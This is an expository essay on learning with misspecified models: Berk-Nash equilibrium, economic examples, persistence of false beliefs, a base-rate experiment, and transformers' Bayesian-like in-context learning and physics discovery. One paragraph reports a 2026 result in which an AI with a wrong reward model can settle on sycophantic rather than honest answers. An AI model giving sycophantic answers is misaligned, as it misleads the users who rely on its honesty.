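The agent's resting point is an example of a general concept that Esponda and Pouzo (2016) introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of the time that the agent takes action $a$. Let $Q(\cdot\mid a)$ be the true distribution of outcomes after that action, and $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)$ the distribution according to hypothesis $\theta$. The shares $\sigma$ are a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if some belief meets two conditions. Every action the agent takes must have the highest expected payoff under that belief, and the belief must give weight only to hypotheses that minimise

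$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\, D\bigl(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\bigr)$$

This is the KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the agent's actions and weighted by how often it takes each one. The best-fitting hypothesis can therefore change when the agent's behaviour does, whereas it stays the same for a learner that has no influence on its data, as with the coin. A Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only that beliefs fit as well as the hypothesis class allows, while a Nash equilibrium requires them to be correct.

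Another example, based on a model that Esponda published in 2008, is a buyer who ignores the link between price and quality. Sellers value their items at anything from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and each item is worth 30 more to the buyer than to its seller. The buyer names a price, and sellers who value their item at less than that accept. At a price of 20, the buyer gets items worth 40 on average. The buyer believes the average would be 40 at any price, and so calculates that 20 is the best offer, with an expected gain of 4 per seller approached. A price of 30 would actually attract better items, worth 45 on average, and raise the gain to 4.5. The buyer never discovers this because the results at a price of 20 match the buyer's expectations.

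There may be several equilibria, or none in which the agent sticks to one action. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the idea to an AI that can give either sycophantic or honest answers and has a wrong model of how they are rewarded. If both kinds of answer earn a reward more than half the time, the AI can settle on either one, even if the other earns more. If both earn a reward less than half the time, it can alternate between them forever. With the right model, it would settle on the kind that earns more.

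*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) considers a learner that uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts on it. In a problem with two actions that can each confirm the belief behind them, the learner ends up repeating one or the other, and chance may determine which. The paper calculates the probability of each outcome.

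An agent's actions may also change the situation it faces next, as a move does in chess. In *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria...*, Zhu and Han (2026) prove that such problems have an equilibrium if there are finitely many situations and actions and some regularity conditions hold. They also give an algorithm for approximating one. Finding an equilibrium directly is hard because a small change in belief can abruptly change the best action, so they smooth the agent's choices by adding a little randomness.

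### A monopolist that never settles on a price

The economist Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a learner with a wrong model may keep changing its behaviour forever. In a version in Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 survey, a monopolist charges either 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20, and the monopolist should always charge 2.

The monopolist assumes that average sales are $\alpha - \beta \times \text{price}$, with $\alpha$ between 33 and 40 and $\beta$ between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits average sales at both prices has $\alpha = 42$ and $\beta = 4$, both outside those ranges.

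After a long time at a price of 2, the only line in the class that fits sales of 34 has $\alpha = 40$ and $\beta = 3$. It predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the monopolist raises the price. If the monopolist then charges 10 for long enough, it will favor lines that fit sales of 2. Those lines all predict sales of between 26.8 and 30 at a price of 2, which would bring in at least 53.6, compared with 20 at a price of 10. The monopolist therefore cuts the price again, and it never settles permanently on either price.

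The share of the time at each price does settle down. Suppose the monopolist has charged 10 for a small share $\sigma$ of the time. The best-fitting line has $\alpha = 40$ and

$$\beta = \frac{3 + 92\sigma}{1 + 24\sigma}$$

The two prices look equally good to the monopolist when $\alpha = 12\beta$, which happens at $\beta = 10/3$ and $\sigma = 1/36$. The monopolist prefers the high price when the share is below 1/36 and the low price when it is above, so the share moves towards 1/36 from either side. The monopolist's estimate keeps crossing this point by smaller and smaller amounts, and the price keeps changing.

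This lowers the monopolist's average revenue to 66.7, only 2% below what it could have earned. The mistake is much easier to detect than the overconfident agent's. The best-fitting line predicts sales of 6.7 at the high price of 10, but the monopolist sells only 2. Its model allows for noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it should be very surprised nearly every time it charges that price.

### When learning settles down

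Esponda and Pouzo's survey collects the known conditions for convergence. If an agent settles on a single action, that action must be a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The monopolist therefore cannot settle on one price, since neither price alone is an equilibrium. Even when an equilibrium exists, learners may never reach it.

Stability requires a stronger condition than equilibrium. An action is a *uniformly strict* equilibrium if it is the only best action under every belief that best fits the data it produces. Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack proved in 2021 that, with finitely many actions and outcomes, learners whose beliefs start close to these best-fitting beliefs converge to the action with high probability if and only if it is a uniformly strict equilibrium. While the agent takes the action, the data keep its beliefs in the region where the action is best. If the agent thinks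 its actions have no effect on outcomes, it has some chance of converging to such an equilibrium from any prior that rules out no hypothesis in the class.

Even if an agent never settles on one action, the share of the time it takes each action may converge in the long run. Researchers approximate the changing shares by a smooth motion in which the share of the agent's current best action always grows. If this motion ends at the same point wherever it starts, the shares converge to that point, as the monopolist's do.

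Planning ahead does not always help, because an agent that cares about the future may keep seeing a benefit in experimenting. Its actions may then fail to converge where a short-sighted agent's would.

A tiny error in the model can be enough to prevent learning. Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii showed this in 2023 with an agent that tests its own talent, which is either low or high. In an illustrative version, an agent that puts in effort $a$ succeeds with probability $0.31 + 0.2a$ if its talent is low and $0.31 + 0.6a$ if it is high. The agent's only mistake is to think that the first term is 0.30. The more certain it is about whether its talent is low or high, the less effort it puts into testing it.

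If the agent's talent is low and it is nearly sure of this, it makes very little effort, say 0.01, and succeeds 31.2% of the time. The low-talent hypothesis predicts 30.2% and the high-talent one 30.6%, so the evidence slowly shifts the agent's belief towards high talent. As the agent becomes sure that its talent is high, its effort falls again, and the evidence still favours high talent. It therefore ends up certain that its talent is high, whether or not this is true. Making the mistake smaller doesn't prevent this, because the agent's effort also becomes arbitrarily small.

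### Which wrong models last

All these agents keep their hypothesis classes forever. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, instead study a population in which each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to better actions become more common. They ask whether a widespread error survives when a few "mutants" add hypotheses to their class.

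A larger class makes a difference only if it explains the existing data better. Errors in a *self-confirming equilibrium*, where some hypothesis in the class perfectly predicts the results of the agent's own actions, therefore persist under every mutation. The overconfident agent and the buyer are both in this position. A mutant of the first agent that also considers an ability of 0 finds that $a=0$ with $f=0$ fits the output at an effort of $-1.38$ exactly as well as $a=1$ with $f=-1.38$. The mutant might guess the true explanation, but the data don't favour it over the other.

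The monopolist's error is easier to remove. A mutant whose model allows $\alpha$ to be 42 and $\beta$ to be 4 fits the sales at both prices. It always charges 2 and earns 68 instead of 66.7, so its model spreads.

A better fit can also make a mutant worse off. Take another monopolist in the same market, whose class allows $\alpha$ only up to 35. After charging 2 for a long time, it settles on $\alpha = 35$ and $\beta = 3$. This model predicts sales of 29 when the real figure is 34. It also predicts revenue of only 50 at the high price, so the monopolist rightly stays with the low one. A mutant that allows $\alpha$ up to 40 fits the 34 perfectly, but it then expects revenue of 100 at the high price, switches to it and earns 20. The original model survives despite its worse fit because its error happens to lead to the right price.

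A mutant who allows $\alpha$ only up to 35.1 would keep charging 2, like everyone else. Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that uniformly strict equilibria resist all such small extensions. These equilibria may still not resist a larger change, such as dropping the assumption that price and quality are unrelated. Other equilibria resist the larger change but not the small one, because mutants who drop an assumption entirely can overshoot the best action.

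Mutants can also help others without doing better themselves. If they try an action that nobody else takes, people with the old model see the results and may change. Variety in preferences helps in a similar way, because people who share a model but have different preferences take different actions and produce data about more of the possibilities. Fudenberg and Lanzani infer that a closed group of similar people is more likely to keep a false belief.

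In competition, a decision maker with a false model can even do better than one with a true model. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If both understand the market, each produces 4 and earns 16. But if one firm's false beliefs make it produce 6 whatever happens, and the other firm knows this, the other does best by producing 3. The mistaken firm then earns 18, and the one that understands the market earns 9. Two mistaken firms would drive the price to 0, so mistaken firms do well only while they mostly meet firms that understand the market.

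*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised 2025) examines when false models can spread in this way. A firm with one fixed false belief may commit to the right output in one market and the wrong output in another, while a firm that learns from data within a false model can adapt to each market. The paper identifies conditions under which only false models that allow learning can invade a population whose model is correct. The best invader resembles an illusion of control, in which agents think the outcome depends only on their own actions.

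They also find pairs of models whose ranking depends on which is more common. Followers of model A can do better than followers of model B against every type of opponent while A is common, but do worse on average once B is common. This can happen because B's followers learn from their matches, and when they play mostly against one another, they get different data and form more useful beliefs. So how a model does with only a few followers may not show how it would do if everyone held it.

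An agent may not escape its mistake by admitting that all its models could be wrong. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies players who judge each action partly by how badly it could turn out if the truth lay somewhat outside their models. These players can still get stuck with beliefs that the feedback from their own play cannot refute. Better feedback reduces the number of ways to get stuck, but more caution doesn't reliably do so. Caution could easily make things worse for the overconfident agent, because it knows from experience that an effort of $-1.38$ gives an output of $-0.38$ but has to guess about efforts it hasn't tried for a long time.

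### An experiment on base rates

People can keep a wrong belief even when their actions don't affect the evidence. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested this with a well-known mistake, *base-rate neglect*. Participants considered 100 projects, of which 15 were successes and 85 failures. A computer picked one at random and gave a test result that was right 80% of the time. After a positive result, the probability of a success is

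$$\frac{0.15\times0.8}{0.15\times0.8+0.85\times0.2} \approx 41\%$$

Many people answer 80% because they ignore how rare successes are. After a negative result, the right answer is 4%, but the same mistake gives 20%.

In the main experiment, half of the 128 students knew the two figures (15 successes and 80% accuracy). The other half knew only that some projects were successes and that the test was imperfect. Everyone did 200 rounds, each with a new project, and saw the test result and the truth after every round. A record of all earlier rounds stayed on the screen. Better answers gave students a better chance of winning $25.

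In the first round, 56% of the people who knew the figures gave exactly the answers that ignore the base rate. Over the 200 rounds, the average answer for a positive result fell from 64% to 54% in the group with the figures and from 60% to 46% in the group without them. Knowing the figures had left people further from the right answer. The difference between the groups disappeared when the researchers left out those who had ignored the base rate in the first round.

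Participants saw plenty of evidence against the 80% answer. On average, each saw about 59 positive results, of which roughly 24 would have been successes. An 80% success rate would have produced about 47. Yet 13% of those who knew the figures answered exactly 80% and 20% in both the first and last rounds.

Esponda and colleagues ran further versions to find out why.

- When the computer told people after the first round that their answers were wrong, the average for a positive result fell to 43%, and those who had started at 80% learned as well as the others.
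- When people could fix their answers for all remaining rounds, half of those who knew the figures did so within about 20 rounds. Only 6% of those without the figures stopped that early.
- When the screen added up the past results for them, the final averages were 44% with the figures and 41% without.

The researchers also fitted a simple learning model. In the group that knew the figures, people gave their first answer for a positive result about as much weight as four observations, and they learned as if they had taken in only one positive result in ten. In the group without the figures, the first answer had the weight of about two observations, and people learned as if they had taken in nearly one positive result in five.

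These participants moved towards 41% when the screen displayed the results clearly, which a learner whose prior gives the right answer zero weight would not have done. Most participants could reach roughly the right answer, but many were too confident to look for it. Some also learned something they could apply to other problems. In a new problem with 95 successes in 100 and an 85% accurate test, 25% of those who had known the figures from the start roughly ignored the base rate, compared with 47% of those who had not.

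A second experiment tested the role of confidence in a voting problem. Each participant voted with a computer. Option 1 paid $6 and won if either of them voted for it. Option 2 paid $10 or nothing, and won only if both voted for it. The computer voted for option 2 only when it would pay $10, so a participant who voted for option 2 would always get $6 or $10. But option 2 looked like a gamble, and many people chose option 1 because they thought it was safer.

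After 99 rounds of feedback, 57% of people who knew the payoffs voted for option 2, compared with 75% of those who had started without knowing them. The researchers then described the same options in a more complicated way, which made people who knew the payoffs less sure of their first answer. This time, 70% of them voted for option 2 by the end, close to the 73% among those who had started without knowing the payoffs.

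## Transformers trained on a fixed set of tasks

The learners discussed so far have hypothesis classes that someone wrote down. A neural network has no written hypothesis class, but after training it can behave as if it had one. The clearest evidence comes from *transformers*, the networks behind today's language models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence.

A transformer can learn a rule from examples in its input while its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. If the input is "3 gives 6, 5 gives 10, 8 gives", a language model will normally continue with 16. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. It resembles Bayesian updating, where the examples are the data and the prior comes from training.

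### How training sets the prior

Suppose a trainer produces each training sequence by picking task $i$ with probability $w_i$ and then sampling from that task's rule. The sequences follow the same mixture that a Bayesian learner with prior weights $w_i$ uses to make predictions. No predictor can have a lower average log loss on these sequences than that mixture, so as a network's training loss approaches the lowest possible value, its predictions must approach the Bayesian learner's.

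If a trainer used only sequences from a fair coin and a coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time, in equal numbers, an ideally trained network would predict exactly like the two-coin learner. No run of heads, however long, would raise its predicted probability of heads on the next flip above 0.75.

No part of the network has to carry out Bayes' rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as *amortized* Bayesian inference, because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and every later input reuses the result. In the estimation problems of *Universal priors* (2026), trained transformers came very close to the exact Bayesian answer. On inputs longer than those in training, they behaved like a learner with a reduced learning rate, roughly the training length divided by the new length. A network trained on inputs of 100 observations and tested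 on inputs of 400 would give the data about a quarter of their usual influence.

*Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that a good average loss is not enough to show that a network is Bayesian. A stronger test compares the network's predictions with those of particular Bayesian learners.

### From a list of tasks to all of them

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with small transformers. Each task was a list of eight numbers, $w$. The network was given up to 16 examples, each pairing an input $x$, also eight numbers, with an output $y = w\cdot x$ plus noise, and had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew $M$ tasks at random and trained the network only on those, with new inputs and new noise every time. They tested it on tasks outside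 this set.

They compared it with two Bayesian learners. One has only the $M$ training tasks in its hypothesis class. The other has a prior that covers every possible $w$, which leads to a standard method called *ridge regression*. Their estimates of $w$ are

$$\hat w_{\text{list}} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\mathsf T}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y$$

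where $E_i$ is the total squared error of training task $i$ on the examples so far, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise (0.25 here), and $X$ and $y$ hold the inputs and outputs.

To see how much the two can differ, suppose each task is a single slope. The training tasks are $y=x$ and $y=-x$, and the new task is $y=0.2x$. After 16 typical examples, the learner with the list gives odds of about 130 billion to one for $y=x$ over $y=-x$, while ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.197.

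With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the learner with the list, doing as well as possible on tasks from training and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to beat that learner on new tasks. At $2^{15}$ (32,768) training tasks, it did about as well as ridge regression, even on tasks midway between two training tasks.

With fewer training tasks than a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, more training on the same tasks tied the network more closely to them. Above the threshold, more training moved the network closer to ridge regression, although predicting from the list of training tasks would have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues therefore called this behaviour non-Bayesian.

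A network might remember its training tasks imprecisely, so they also tried blurring each task on the list by the best possible amount. The transformer still did better on new tasks. The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of $w$ doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possibilities grows exponentially with that length.

A network above the threshold has a much larger but still limited effective hypothesis class. If it behaves like ridge regression, it can represent every linear rule but no curved ones. Given examples of $y=x^2$ with inputs spread evenly around zero, it would fit the best linear rule, which has a slope near zero, and so predict about 0 every time.

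### Why the switch happens

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) models training itself as Bayesian. They describe a network's predictions as a weighted average of those of a *memorizing* predictor, whose hypothesis class contains only the training tasks, and a *generalizing* predictor, whose class covers the whole family of tasks. In one set-up, the tasks are urns of coloured balls, and the generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each colour. With two colours, it is the even-spread learner from the coin examples.

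The log odds of the memorizing predictor after $N$ training steps are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower its loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta K^\beta$ is a penalty for its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity from compressed file sizes and fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' behaviour.

Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalizes. The memorizing predictor has a lower loss on the training tasks, so with enough training the network switches to it and gets worse at new tasks. Adding tasks lengthens the list that the predictor has to memorize, which raises the penalty and delays the switch. If $\alpha$ were 1/2, doubling the penalty would quadruple the amount of training before the switch.

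The formula matched the networks very well with only three fitted numbers for each group of 11 training runs. In linear regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. The complexity measure is less convincing, because the researchers had to multiply the generalizing predictor's file size by five to get a good fit for three of the classification set-ups.

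Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression. In their runs with many tasks, the networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, but faster towards the memorizing one. The threshold might therefore only be the number of tasks above which memorizing takes longer than anyone had trained.

A later test suggests two thresholds. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from different numbers of ten-state Markov chains, processes in which each state depends only on the one before it.

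| Chains in training | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorizes the chains and fails on new ones |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learns to handle new chains, then memorizes after more training |
| More than about 7,000 | Should keep handling new chains however long training lasts |

The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how the time before memorizing grew with the number of chains. Gibson and colleagues suspect it reflects how many chains the network can store.

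They explain the lower threshold as a race between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, building on *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024). Slowing learning in the generalizing circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorization, raised it about tenfold. A preference for simplicity alone can't easily explain the first result, because slowing a circuit changes neither the loss nor the complexity of the rule it ends up with, so learning speed seems to matter as well.

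The memorizing networks also contained something close to a posterior. One layer summarized the sequence so far in a vector that identified the chain. Replacing this vector with one from a different chain made the network predict for that chain instead.

### Where the comparison with Bayes breaks down

Even so, researchers can't observe a network's hypothesis class directly. They infer it from the network's predictions, and the predictions of a network partway between two Bayesian learners match neither. A language model gives every possible next item some probability, so it never rules out a sequence. But this does little by itself to help it learn a hypothesis outside its class, since the two-coin learner never ruled out a run of heads either.

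A more important difference is that training can change a network's effective prior. Unlike Bayes' rule, further training on new tasks can teach a network a rule it previously could not infer from any number of examples. Training can also remove rules, as it did when the networks stopped handling new chains. But while a network is only reading its input, its parameters are fixed, so it can infer only what its past training allows.

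A broad enough training mixture can cover subjects that nobody put into it. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on artificial sequences that picks up the structure of natural language from its input alone. Other researchers have trained transformers on the output of random programs to approximate the Solomonoff prior.

### Orbits without forces

Physics is a harder test, because a network can predict the observations correctly without learning the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

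The researchers then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. It is almost impossible to infer a small planet's mass from its orbit, so they included two correct forces from each test orbit in the extra training. The model then only had to work out how the force changes with distance. If the distance doubles, for example, the force falls to a quarter.

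The network did this badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that described its answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they ran the search on the answers of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

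The network had little need to represent forces in its original training. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and a network that fitted ellipses could predict every position. Using Newton's account therefore could not give a lower loss than using Johannes Kepler's description of the ellipses. The two differ only on quantities the network was never trained to predict, such as the size of the force.

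In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) varied how many past positions a transformer could see, and got it to represent forces by reducing that number. Vafa's network had received positions as arbitrary labels for 7,000 intervals, and had to learn which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues also used ordinary coordinates instead of labels, and added noise during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own errors.

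With 100 positions, the network's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly, and the force less well. With only two, it encoded the force almost exactly. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network has to calculate the acceleration. The network that saw 100 positions still made better predictions, so lower prediction error would have led a researcher to choose the one that was worse at representing forces.

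This result depends on all of Liu's orbits having a star of the same mass. In Vafa's data, the stars ranged from half the Sun's mass to five times it. Two positions don't determine the star's mass, so a network given only two could not have computed the forces in Vafa's systems. Liu and colleagues also measured only what the network encoded and did not test whether it could apply Newton's law to a new task.

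### Models that can run experiments

Vafa and colleagues gave a similar problem to three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a single prompt with 450 positions of a planet and ten correct force values, which were not identified as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training data certainly covered Newton's law.

A short program could have done much better. In the published sample prompt, the planet's distance from its star falls from 27.0 to 25.6 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, which raises the force by 11%. Ten values spread along that path are enough to find the exponent in Newton's law to within about 1%, even though the positions are rounded. A model that can write and run such a program can try many formulas, including ones it would have thought unlikely, and keep whichever fits, instead of having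 to infer the rule in one pass.

NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests how well language models can find physical laws by experiment. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the benchmark has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Each task hides an altered version of a known law, so a model that gives the textbook law gets it wrong. The model chooses experiments, sees the results and proposes an equation. In some tasks the hidden law is part of a larger system, and the model is given the system's other equations.

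*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) ran the whole benchmark three times with each of several Gemini models and twice with Muse-Glimmer-30B. Gemini 4 Argon judged whether each proposed equation had the same form as the hidden one, ignoring the values of constants, and a second score compared the two equations' predictions on 5,000 new inputs. A flexible curve could predict well and still fail on form, much as the orbit network did.

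A model that has learned a familiar law can still propose an unfamiliar one, as an example from a related benchmark, *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), shows. Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments in an artificial world with gravity. It proposed that the force is inversely proportional to distance, rather than to the square of distance as in Newton's law, and wrote this as a program that could be fitted to the data.

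The altered laws in such benchmarks are mostly built from familiar parts. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more demanding test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive something like general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915.

The mathematics of curved spaces was in print by 1911, so such a model could at least state the theory. It would have little data to guide it there, mainly the orbit of Mercury. Success would show that a network can reach a theory absent from its training data, provided that the data included no later text. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have been unable to form the theory, or might not have searched for long enough to find it.
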